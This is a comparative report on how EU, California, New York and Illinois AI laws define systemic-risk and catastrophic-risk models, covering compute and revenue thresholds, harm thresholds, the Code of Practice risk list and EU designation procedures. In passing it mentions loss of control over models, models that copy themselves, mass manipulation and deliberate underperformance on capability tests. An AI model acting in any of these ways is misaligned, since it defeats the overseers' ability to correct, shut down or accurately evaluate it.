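# How AI laws in the EU, California and New York define systemic-risk and catastrophic-risk models

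## The laws compared and what their definitions measure

Since 2024 the European Union and three American states have enacted laws that place extra duties on the developers of the most powerful AI models. These are general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, which a company trains on a very broad collection of data and other people then put to many uses. The EU's term is "general-purpose AI model" (GPAI model), while the state laws use "foundation model". Legislators wanted the duties to cover only a small group of the most powerful models, so they had to define that group in words and numbers. They also had to specify which dangers the developers must deal with, because none of these laws makes a developer answerable for everything that can go wrong with AI.

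This report compares the EU AI Act, California's SB 1047 (which the governor vetoed), California's SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act, both as the governor signed it in 2025 and as the legislature rewrote it in 2026.

### Status and dates

The EU AI Act is by far the broadest of these laws, and most of it concerns other matters, such as banned practices and high-risk uses. The European Commission proposed it in 2021 as a law on AI systems. The Council and the Parliament added the chapter on general-purpose models later, according to the implementation timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The EU published the Act on 12 July 2024, and DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* gives 1 August 2024 as the day it entered into force. The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but enforcement, including fines, began only on 2 August 2026.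 An amending law of May 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems, but the threshold for identifying powerful models is still 10^25 operations in the consolidated text of July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 51* page.

California's legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September (BillSponsor, *California Senate Bill 1047*), partly because it singled out models by their scale and cost. On 29 September 2025, he signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the vetoed bill as a stricter version of the new law. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Through the end of that year, it is the only one of the new state laws with binding duties.

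New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December. Hochul also negotiated a chapter amendment, which is a second law that alters one the legislature has just passed, and signed it on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, the Assembly print of the amendment, repeals the whole 2025 article, replaces it with a new one and moves the start date to 1 January 2027. The first version was due to take effect ninety days after signing, which was 19 March 2026 according to the *2025 End of Session Report*, so the 2025 wording was nominally in force for eight days before Hochul signed the replacement.

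That superseded wording matters because it is closer to SB 1047 than any other wording a governor has signed, and because some commentators still treat it as current. In July 2026, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, attributed to New York a $100 million training-cost test and a 100-person harm threshold, both of which the state had removed in March.

### Inputs, capabilities and harms

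A legislature that wants to single out some models can measure what went into them, what they can do, or how much damage they might cause.

The usual input is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers (often many billions of them) that determine how it turns an input into an output. The computer runs data through the model, measures how far off the result is, changes the weights slightly, and repeats. Nearly all of this work is multiplying and adding numbers, typically in floating-point format, which computers use to store numbers with a fractional part. Each such calculation is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The EU's legal definition, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, is slightly wider: "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". The American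 laws also count operations on whole numbers. More weights or more training data mean more operations, so the total roughly measures the scale of the training.

The EU threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and the American threshold is ten times that, 10^26. A FLOP count measures an amount of work and is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures speed. The California Legislature's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), used both. It defined a "computing cluster" as linked machines with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. At exactly that speed, a cluster would perform 10^25 operations in 100,000 seconds, or just under 28 hours, and 10^26 in about eleven and a half days. Real training runs take longer because they fall well short of the theoretical maximum.

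Training cost can also measure input, because compute has a price. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act added a training-cost test to the compute test, with the cost calculated from market prices for cloud computing. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act use the annual revenue of the developer and its affiliates, which describes the company rather than the model.

A capability is something a model can do, as found by testing. The EU defines "high-impact capabilities" relative to other models, as those that match or exceed what the most advanced general-purpose models have shown. A capability can also be defined independently of other models, as with the ability to give expert-level help with making a biological weapon. The American laws include several capabilities of this kind but do not use them to decide which models to cover.

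Harm thresholds are measured in deaths, injuries or dollars. SB 53 sets its threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

These measurements become available at different times. A developer can estimate compute before training starts and count it afterwards. Capabilities can be tested only once there is a model, and the size of a harm is a forecast until the harm has happened. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's main definitions every year. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These are roughly the criteria for a good threshold, and compute does well on the first two.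 It does less well on the third because outsiders often have to estimate the figure. A count of operations also cannot establish by itself that a model is dangerous.

### Deciding who has duties, and what the duties concern

Some definitions in these laws determine which models and companies have duties, while others determine which dangers those companies must manage. The same criteria can appear in both kinds of definition, and a reader who confuses the two will misread the laws, especially the American ones.

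SB 53 determines which models and developers are in scope by compute and revenue, not by catastrophic risk. A "frontier model" is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, a "frontier developer" is whoever trains one, and a "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer whose group had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. "Catastrophic risk" is defined as a risk from a frontier developer's handling of a frontier model, so a company must already be in scope before the term can apply to it. The amended RAISE Act has the same structure. The two earlier American texts did too, but they used the term "critical harm", which covered only harm from models above the compute and cost thresholds or from certain models derived from them.

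Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations, and tests reveal that it can guide a novice through making a nerve agent. The laboratory has no duties under SB 53, because it used less than a tenth of the threshold amount of computation. Now suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue spends 2 × 10^26 operations on a model that is mediocre at everything. SB 53 applies to that company in full, and it has to publish a document on how it manages catastrophic risks. California's legislators acknowledged in their findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need another law.

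The EU AI Act draws a less clear line between which models carry extra duties and what those duties are, because the term "systemic risk" helps define both. The Act calls the class "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", but a model can be included without proof that it poses such a risk. Article 51 classifies models by their high-impact capabilities, and Article 3 defines systemic risk as a risk specific to those capabilities. The 10^25 threshold creates only a presumption that a model has them. The nerve-agent model falls below the threshold, but it could still enter the class if its general capabilities matched those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decided that its capabilities or impact were equivalent. Article 55(1) requires providers of models in the class to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level.

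The definition of systemic risk can affect which companies the EU law covers, whereas the definition of catastrophic risk in California and New York affects only what companies already covered must do. It can still matter a great deal, depending on the duties attached to the term. SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the first version of the RAISE Act, had a similar ban on deployment. Under either ban, a broader definition of "critical harm" would have made more releases unlawful. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act contain no such ban. They use catastrophic risk to define what developers' required frameworks, assessments and incident reports must cover, and they prohibit developers from making materially false or misleading statements about that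 risk.

### The definitions side by side

In the table, "only within the harm term" means that the law lists dangerous things a model might do in its definition of the harm, but they don't affect whether the law applies. The last two rows show how much New York's law changed within about three months.

| Law | Compute | Capability | Money | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP (presumption) | High-impact capabilities, or Commission decision | None | Systemic risk, no figure |
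| SB 1047 (vetoed) | More than 10^26 | Only within the harm term | Training cost above $100m | Mass casualties, or $500m damage |
| SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Only within the harm term | Group revenue above $500m, for the fuller duties | More than 50 killed or seriously injured, or more than $1bn damage |
| RAISE Act, 2025 wording | More than 10^26, or distilled from such a model | Only within the harm term | Training cost above $100m ($5m if distilled) | 100 killed or seriously injured, or $1bn damage |
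| RAISE Act, 2026 wording | More than 10^26 | Only within the harm term | Group revenue above $500m, for the fuller duties | More than 50 killed or seriously injured, or more than $1bn damage |

Distillation, in the fourth row, means training a model on the outputs of another, usually larger, model. The money column refers to "fuller duties" for SB 53 and the 2026 RAISE Act because both laws have two tiers. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold still has to publish basic facts about each new model and report serious incidents, but it does not have to write a risk framework. The definitions used for the last row are on the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* page, and their wording is almost identical to California's.

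In the EU, the provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), and must assess and mitigate the systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, a large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk and publish a report with each new frontier model. It must also send state authorities summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use of its models, and report critical safety incidents.

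### Illinois

On 6 July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which made Illinois the third state with a law of this type. Its drafters adopted California's definitions almost word for word. The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, defines catastrophic risk with the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion and the same requirement of a single incident. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls that definition "virtually identical" to the other two states' and confirms that the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue also match.

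The definitions differ only slightly. Under the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that one chamber sent to the other, giving a third party access to a model mainly for research does not count as deploying it. California's exception mentions only developing and evaluating the model.

The laws' duties differ more than their definitions. Only Illinois requires a large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year, and the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident is 72 hours in Illinois and New York but 15 days in California. This explains why law firms have described the trend so differently. Wiley described the amended RAISE Act as another unique state standard, while Davis Wright Tremaine regards the three laws together as a de facto national standard. Davis Wright Tremaine's description fits the definitions better,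 because a company that is a large frontier developer in California is, with rare exceptions, also one in New York and Illinois, and a company that isn't one in California is rarely one in the other two states. Most of the Illinois act takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's, and its framework and audit duties take effect a year later.

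## Systemic risk and high-impact capabilities in the EU AI Act

Under Article 51(1)(a), a general-purpose model falls into the EU's strictest class if it has high-impact capabilities. Article 3(64), on the European Commission's page of definitions, defines these as capabilities that equal or surpass those "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". Despite the name, the definition does not mention impact, and a model meets it by being about as capable as the most advanced models.

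Article 3(65) ties systemic risk to those capabilities and adds some further conditions. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, the legislators considered systemic risks to result from particularly high capabilities, so a model with such capabilities should count as presenting systemic risks. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law, which explain the articles and guide their interpretation but impose no duties.

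### The definition clause by clause

The Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, so both an unlikely catastrophe and a nearly certain moderate harm can count as risks.

Under the Act, a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". If a weak chatbot from years ago can write a phishing email as well as the newest model can, phishing emails of that quality are not a systemic risk, however many people fall for them. This requirement becomes harder to apply as capabilities spread to weaker models. Suppose that at first only the most advanced models can guide a novice through growing a pathogen, and that two years later mid-range models can too. The danger is now more widespread, but on a strict reading it is no longer systemic because it is no longer specific to high-impact capabilities. The text allows that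 reading, though a regulator would probably resist it.

The risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market". Grammatically, this phrase governs what comes after it, so a lethal epidemic would qualify because of its effect on the market. This odd wording reflects the Act's legal basis, mainly the EU's power to regulate its internal market. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), written for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, omits the market from its paraphrase of the definition.

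That impact can come from reach, or how widely people and businesses use the models. A slight bias against some job applicants matters much more if half of Europe's employers use the model to sort CVs than if ten firms do. The impact can also come from "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects", which include harms that have not happened yet, unless nobody could have anticipated them. The effects must be on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A model that suppressed free expression on a large scale could meet this test even if it injured no one and damaged no property. That harm alone would not be enough under the American definitions.

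The last condition is that the harm "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", which runs from the model's provider, through the companies that build products on the model, to the people and organisations that use those products. A security flaw in a model that a thousand apps depend on fits this condition well. A single terrorist who gets instructions for making a weapon from a chatbot fits less well, because the harm then spreads through a population rather than a chain of suppliers. The legislators evidently meant to include such cases, since the examples on the European Commission's *Recital 110* page include models that lower the barriers to developing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

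None of these clauses specifies a number of deaths or a sum in euros. Other definitions in Article 3 have concrete tests. One death is enough for a "serious incident", and one kind of "widespread infringement" must occur in at least three member states. For systemic risk, the drafters gave only examples, including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, discrimination, disinformation and models that copy themselves. The closest Recital 110 comes to setting a scale is its example of a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community".

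### A bar that rises with each release

Because the test is relative, a model's status depends partly on what other companies release. Suppose regulators used a single exam, and in January they counted the three best models, which scored 80, 78 and 77, as the most advanced. By December, the three best models score 95, 93 and 91. The model that scored 77 has not changed and can help with a cyberattack just as well as before, but it no longer has high-impact capabilities.

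The Act does not specify how many models count as the most advanced, so the example depends on an assumed number. If only the leading model counts, the bar in January was 80 and the other two models never met it. If the top ten count, a model that scored 65 might have qualified. Models that laboratories keep for internal research seem not to raise the bar, since the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.

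In a set of questions and answers, the European Commission ties systemic risk to the most advanced models "at any given point in time", or to others with an equivalent impact, so the standard changes as models improve. Article 51 does not spell out how a model leaves the class once better ones have overtaken it. The presumption based on training compute does not expire either, so it still covers an outdated model trained with more than 10^25 operations until the threshold is raised or the provider successfully contests the presumption.

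There is a reasonable case for a relative test. New dangers are likely to appear first in the most advanced models, before anyone has experience with them, and a fixed test of capability would gradually cover nearly every model on the market. An old model may also add little danger once anyone can get a better one. The EU's code of practice applies this idea to model theft. A provider need not follow the code's security commitment for a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. But the idea holds only if the people who might misuse the older model can also get the better one. If the better model's developer keeps it behind careful safeguards, a poorly guarded older model is no less dangerous.

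### The missing benchmarks

Article 51(1)(a) calls for evaluation with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Without agreed benchmarks, neither a provider nor a regulator can tell whether a model matches the most advanced ones, unless the gap is obvious.

The Commission appears not to have adopted any benchmarks or indicators for high-impact capabilities. Article 51(3) lets it add them through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, but the Commission's reproduction of Article 51 from the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 lists none. Adoption does not seem close either. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal Commission list from February put a review of the compute threshold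 among the year's priorities and the systemic-risk criteria among the items to set aside. It was uncertain whether this ruled out adopting the criteria in 2026.

The most developed proposal comes from outside experts. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, suggest combining a model's results on several public benchmarks into one score and comparing it with the score of a reference model. Their basket has six:

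- MMLU-Pro, multiple-choice questions with ten options each
- GPQA-diamond, hard questions that can take a human expert more than half an hour
- MATH-level-5, the hardest level of a mathematical reasoning test
- HumanEval, relatively simple programming problems
- parts of SWE-Bench-verified and MLE-Bench, in which the model works as an agent on software and machine-learning engineering

They set the weights using principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the combination of scores that varies most across models. They interpret this combination as general capability. Their worked example uses more than 30 models and only the first four benchmarks. To calculate a model's score, they express each result as a fraction of 1, multiply it by its weight (3.27 for GPQA-diamond, 2.60 for MMLU-Pro, 2.30 for MATH-level-5 and 1.98 for HumanEval), add the four products and subtract 5.25.

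For illustration, they used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference model, which put the threshold at 0.99. A hypothetical model with 70% on MMLU-Pro, 45% on GPQA-diamond, 50% on MATH-level-5 and 85% on HumanEval would score about 0.87, below the threshold. If its GPQA-diamond result alone rose to 50%, its score would be about 1.04 and it would qualify as having high-impact capabilities. Testing would end early for weak models to save money. For example, a model below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests, though the percentages are only illustrative.

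The formula shows that the definition can be made workable, but someone must first choose the reference model, which determines how many companies are in the class. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave that choice to the enforcement authority as a legal and political matter. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and would now be a very low bar. The benchmarks also become outdated. The proposal treats a benchmark as saturated when the three best models are within one percentage point of its ceiling, because it can then no longer distinguish between them. Hobbhahn and colleagues concede that HumanEval may have reached that point by May 2025. They therefore want the benchmarks, the threshold and the test procedures revised every six months, a demanding schedule for the Commission, which has not yet adopted a first set.

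Self-testing would also give companies a reason to make their models score poorly on purpose. Hobbhahn and colleagues reply that a poor public score deters customers, and that if the regulator gets much better performance from the model using the same method, its result should replace the company's. The first reply would be weaker for a company that competes on price or doesn't publish its scores.

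A more basic problem is that none of the six benchmarks measures danger. Under Recital 111, the tools should strongly predict a model's generality, its capabilities and the associated systemic risk, and Hobbhahn and colleagues expressly leave open whether their method is suitable for the legal classification. Vanschoren argues in the separate study that high capability is not the same as high risk, and that a model somewhat behind the frontier may still help with a nuclear attack or a cyberattack. Vanschoren therefore proposes adding safety benchmarks, which test directly for harmful outputs and behaviour. These are less mature than the capability tests, especially for manipulation. To limit costs, Vanschoren would reserve the more rigorous ones for models that pass a capability threshold or are meant for high-risk fields, so some dangerous models behind the frontier would still not undergo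 them.

Both studies belong to a collection of six that the European Commission (2025) expects to inform its work under the Act, but neither represents the Commission's position. For now, the compute presumption mostly determines which models count as having high-impact capabilities, although Article 51(1)(a) nominally assigns that role to capability tests.

### How the Code of Practice narrows the risks

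Once a model is in the class, its provider has to know which risks to look for. The most detailed answer is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that providers can follow to comply with the Act. Independent experts whom the Commission appointed spent nine months drafting the part on systemic risk, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signatories must always treat four risks as systemic:

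- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks: the model enables attacks or accidents, for instance by making such weapons significantly easier to develop or use.
- Loss of control: people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- Cyber offence: the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for instance by finding vulnerabilities automatically.
- Harmful manipulation: the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of important decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personal targeting.

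This list is much shorter than the one in Recital 110. It omits discrimination, privacy and illegal content, but signatories can't ignore them, because they must also list other risks the model might pose to the five interests in the Act. The examples they must draw on include public mental health, the environment, the welfare of animals and other non-humans, economic security, concentration of power, and child sexual abuse material. Signatories then examine the nature and sources of each risk and decide whether it is systemic. The Code's essential characteristics of a systemic risk follow Article 3(65): the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, it has a significant impact on the Union market, and that impact can spread at scale across the value chain. Features such as speed, irreversibility and the power of a few people to cause disproportionate harm add weight but are not essential.

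If a signatory decides that one of these other risks is systemic, it must treat that risk almost the same way as the four listed risks. It must write scenarios, evaluate the model, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and hold the model back unless the risk is acceptable. The main difference is how the signatory judges acceptability. For the four listed risks, it must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. For other risks, it may use different criteria where tiers are unsuitable.

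The scope of systemic risk therefore narrows mostly when the provider decides which risks count. For example, small, old models also show racial bias, so a provider can argue that this risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities and consider it no further. The wording of Article 3(65) favours that argument. Recital 110 favours the opposite view, since it names harmful bias among the risks that deserve attention, and *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, another of the Commission's external studies, treats bias as a risk that becomes systemic through wide use. Recital 111 also presents reach as an alternative to high capabilities, which Article 3(65) does not. The Code cannot resolve this disagreement, because the Act's definitions prevail over it.

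The experts who chaired the drafting want the narrower reading. In a statement published with the chapter, they say the core of the definition is that the risk must be specific to frontier models, and they ask the Commission to announce that it will interpret the duties as covering only such risks.

### Two hard cases

Suppose a company trains a general model that is among the best in the world, but first removes everything it can find about pathogens, toxins and nuclear materials from the training data. The model still counts as a systemic-risk model, because classification under Article 51(1)(a) depends on overall capability, and the model still matches the most advanced ones at reasoning, programming and most other things. The Code lists filtering of training data as a way to mitigate risk, so the filtering helps the company show that the remaining risk is acceptable, but the company must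 still assess that risk. The company also cannot easily take the lighter route that the Code offers for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the old one on general capabilities as well as on dangerous ones, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.

This is sensible up to a point, since filtering out biology doesn't prevent cyberattacks or loss of control, and a model with access to a search engine may recover some of the missing knowledge. But even if the company somehow dealt with every serious danger, the law would still label its model as one "with systemic risk" for as long as it stayed at the frontier. According to Technology's Legal Edge, a law-firm blog, the Commission's guidelines let a provider contest the classification by pointing to the model's capabilities, but a model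 can become less dangerous without becoming less capable.

By contrast, a dangerous model can fall outside the systemic-risk class because it is too narrow. An example is a model trained only on genetic and protein sequences that can design a more transmissible virus but can't write a letter or add up a bill. Article 51 classifies only general-purpose models, which must show "significant generality" and competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Commission can't designate this model either, because the criteria in the EU AI Act's *Annex XIII* also apply only to general-purpose models.

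The definition also leaves open how different tasks must be, so the provider of a biological model might worry that predicting structures, designing proteins and classifying mutations count as distinct tasks. *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models* proposes measuring generality across four cognitive domains, which include comprehension and expression as well as quantitative and logical reasoning. A sequence model would presumably do badly on most of them. It could still matter indirectly under the Act, because the Code counts access to tools, including other AI models, as a source of systemic risk. If a frontier chatbot can operate the biological model for a user, the chatbot's provider has to take that into account, but these provisions place no such duty on the biological model's developer.

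### Criticisms and replies

Many objections concern vagueness. MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* complained that the draft gave providers wide discretion to decide whether a risk such as election manipulation had reached the threshold. The final Code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to define measurable tiers for manipulation, justify them in writing and give the AI Office their reasoning, but signatories still choose the tiers. A threshold based on a fixed number of deaths would give more certainty and would suit an engineered epidemic well enough, but it would be useless for a rigged election. As long as the EU wants its definition of systemic risk to cover democracy and fundamental rights as well as public safety, some vagueness is unavoidable.

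A separate complaint concerns how many companies and risks the law covers. Vanschoren warns that a label applied too widely could burden smaller developers disproportionately, while one applied too narrowly would leave serious dangers unaddressed. The Code's chairs drafted their chapter on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it, and they cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass the compute threshold within a few years. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, published in April 2026, Bertuzzi reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold and that the Commission had not committed to doing so. The concern about the number of companies stems from the compute threshold, since the definition of high-impact capabilities would keep the class small if it were applied directly. The requirement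 that a risk be specific to the frontier strongly limits the range of risks on paper, but its effect depends on how willing the Commission is to enforce it against the long list in Recital 110.

The scheme also lacks model-by-model evidence that high-impact capabilities create systemic risk. Critics can call it circular, because it treats models with high-impact capabilities as presenting systemic risk and defines systemic risk as risk specific to those capabilities. The definitions are not strictly circular, however, because Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities without mentioning risk. The defence for classifying models without such evidence is that it usually comes too late. According to Recital 111, the full range of a model's capabilities may become clear only after release, and classification mainly obliges the provider to investigate. This is a good reason to examine frontier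 models first, but a poor one for calling them models "with systemic risk" before they have been examined.

The word "systemic" misleads readers who know it from finance, where it usually means that one institution's failure spreads through its dealings with others until the whole system is in trouble. Under the AI Act, the risk of a single attack aided by a single model can count as systemic. The Digital Services Act had already loosened the term in EU law, using it for the effects of very large online platforms on matters such as elections, fundamental rights and the well-being of minors. AI risk does somewhat resemble financial risk when thousands of products depend on one model and share its faults, much as banks that hold the same bad asset share the losses. But the Code lists cascading effects only among the features that strengthen the case for calling a risk systemic, so a risk can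 be systemic in the EU's sense without any contagion.

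## How the EU designates a model and how a provider can contest it

A general-purpose model can be classified as systemic-risk in two ways. Under Article 51(1)(a), it qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, and a provider must report a model that meets the 10^25 FLOP presumption. Under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission can designate a model by deciding that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those in point (a).

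### Notification by the provider

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition in Article 51(1)(a), or of learning that it will. The two weeks will often start before training does, because companies allocate computing power to large training runs in advance. In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission therefore expects providers to estimate total training compute before the main run begins. A company that decides on 1 March to do a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP has until 15 March to notify, even if it won't have a working model until the autumn. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must track the compute it actually uses and notify the Commission if the total later looks likely to exceed it.

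In the notification, providers give the estimate to two significant figures and explain how they reached it. They file the notification through EU SEND, a secure document platform.

Read literally, Article 52 also requires a provider to notify the Commission of a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP if the model has high-impact capabilities. But the Commission considers that only compute figures trigger notification until it adopts benchmarks or other indicators. The provider of a highly capable model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP would therefore not have to notify the Commission, which would have to find the model on its own.

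The Commission can designate a model even if its provider failed to give the required notification. The provider's extra duties then apply from the day the model met the condition, so failing to notify doesn't delay them. The Commission can also fine the provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

### Designation and the scientific panel

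The European Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, including on how to classify models. The Commission has recruited 60 experts for renewable 24-month terms. One of them is Marius Hobbhahn, who co-wrote the proposal for a combined benchmark score.

An alert needs the support of at least a simple majority of the panel's members, under the implementing regulation reproduced in Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). With 60 members, that is 31 votes. According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel can issue an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model meets the conditions of Article 51 or poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level". The panel must set out the facts and its reasons. After informing the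 AI Board, on which the member states sit, the Commission may then investigate. It isn't obliged to designate the model after an alert, and it can also designate a model without one.

The panel can issue an alert because a model poses a concrete risk, but to designate the model the Commission has to apply Annex XIII, which has no criterion for how dangerous a model is. For example, if the panel reported that a mid-sized general model gives reliable help with nerve agents, the Commission would have to treat that finding as an evaluation of the model's capabilities.

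### The criteria in Annex XIII

The annex to the EU AI Act has seven criteria, lettered (a) to (g). The first three measure inputs:

- **(a) Parameters.** These are the adjustable numbers in the model, mostly its weights. The count shows how big a model is but not how well its developer trained it. It can also mislead, because some designs use only a small part of the model for each word they process.
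- **(b) The quality or size of the data set.** Size can be measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. The Annex has no unit for quality.
- **(c) Training compute.** The Commission can count it in FLOP or infer it from the cost, duration and energy use of the training, which helps when a provider won't disclose the figure.

These three measures overlap heavily. For a typical language model, training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. A model that is large on two of them will therefore be large on the third, so counting all three as separate evidence would give scale too much weight.

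Two criteria concern what the model does:

- **(d) Input and output modalities**, such as text to text or text to image. The Commission is to consider the state of the art for each modality and the specific type of input and output, with biological sequences as an example. This criterion mostly describes a model's kind, but it allows the Commission to compare a video generator with other video generators.
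- **(e) Benchmarks and evaluations of capabilities.** These include how many tasks the model can do without further training, how readily it learns new ones, its autonomy and scalability, and the tools it has access to. This is the most direct measure of capability in the Annex.

The last two measure exposure, or how many people and firms the model reaches:

- **(f) High impact on the internal market due to reach.** The Act presumes this when the provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union.
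- **(g) The number of registered end users.** The Annex gives no figure.

The 10,000 in point (f) is the only number in the Annex. A model with that many business users is presumed to have a high impact on the market through its reach, which is one of the seven criteria. Meeting that threshold doesn't by itself put the model in the class or require its provider to notify anyone. The Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant online platforms, uses the same number but counts business users who were active during the year. Annex XIII requires only that they be registered and that the model be available to them.

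The Annex does not weight its criteria or set a minimum score. The Commission must take the criteria into account, and Recital 111 calls for an "overall assessment" of them, but a single criterion could decide the outcome. The Commission writes in its FAQ on AI agents that a model's level of autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive". Two officials could therefore apply the Annex correctly to the same model and reach opposite results. Article 52(4) lets the Commission make the criteria more precise by updating the Annex through delegated acts.

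### A popular open-weight model below the threshold

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Suppose a company releases one with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb puts its training compute at 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is 63% of the threshold, so the Act's presumption does not apply, and the company has not notified the Commission. This example and the other facts in the table are invented.

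| Criterion | The model | Support for designation |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Parameters | 70 billion | Weak |
| (b) Data | 15 trillion tokens, carefully filtered | Moderate |
| (c) Compute | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | Moderate, since it is below the line |
| (d) Modalities | Text and images in, text out | Weak |
| (e) Capabilities | Well behind the best models on benchmarks, but able to use software tools unattended | Mixed |
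| (f) Business reach | 4,000 business accounts in the EU, and 30,000 firms running downloaded copies | Depends on how the Commission counts |
| (g) End users | 2 million accounts on the company's own chatbot | Some, though there is no figure to compare it with |

Point (f) is the hardest to apply. If only the company's own customers count, the figure is 4,000 and the presumption does not apply. Counting the 30,000 firms that run downloaded copies would better measure the model's reach, but many of them may never have registered with anyone. If a cloud provider also offers the model to its 60,000 registered business customers in the EU, the presumption applies on a literal reading, even if most of them never try the model, because it has been made available to all of them. The criterion suits a service that customers sign up for, but it can badly undercount or overcount the users of a model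 that is freely distributed.

Even if the Commission settles on the higher number, it still has to find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a model with high-impact capabilities. With these benchmark results, it would have to rely on impact, which Article 51(1)(b) expressly allows. The company would answer that a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, which its model lacks, so wide use of an ordinary model can't create one. That argument is serious, and a designation based on popularity alone would be vulnerable in court. If the same model came close to the best ones on benchmarks, as a small but well-trained model can, the company's argument would be much weaker, and wide use would strengthen an already good case for designation.

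Designation would end this company's open-source exemptions from some of the Act's documentation duties and, if it is based outside the EU, from the duty to appoint a representative there, because those exemptions don't cover systemic-risk models. The company would also have to assess and mitigate systemic risks from the moment the Commission informed it of the decision. These duties would come late for an open-weight model that had already become popular, because thousands of firms would have copies that the company could not recall or change.

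### Contesting the classification

A provider whose model has crossed the compute threshold can argue that the model should not be classified as presenting systemic risk. Article 52(2) allows the provider to present these arguments "with its notification", so in practice it has the same two weeks to make them. It must show that, because of its specific characteristics, the model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks.

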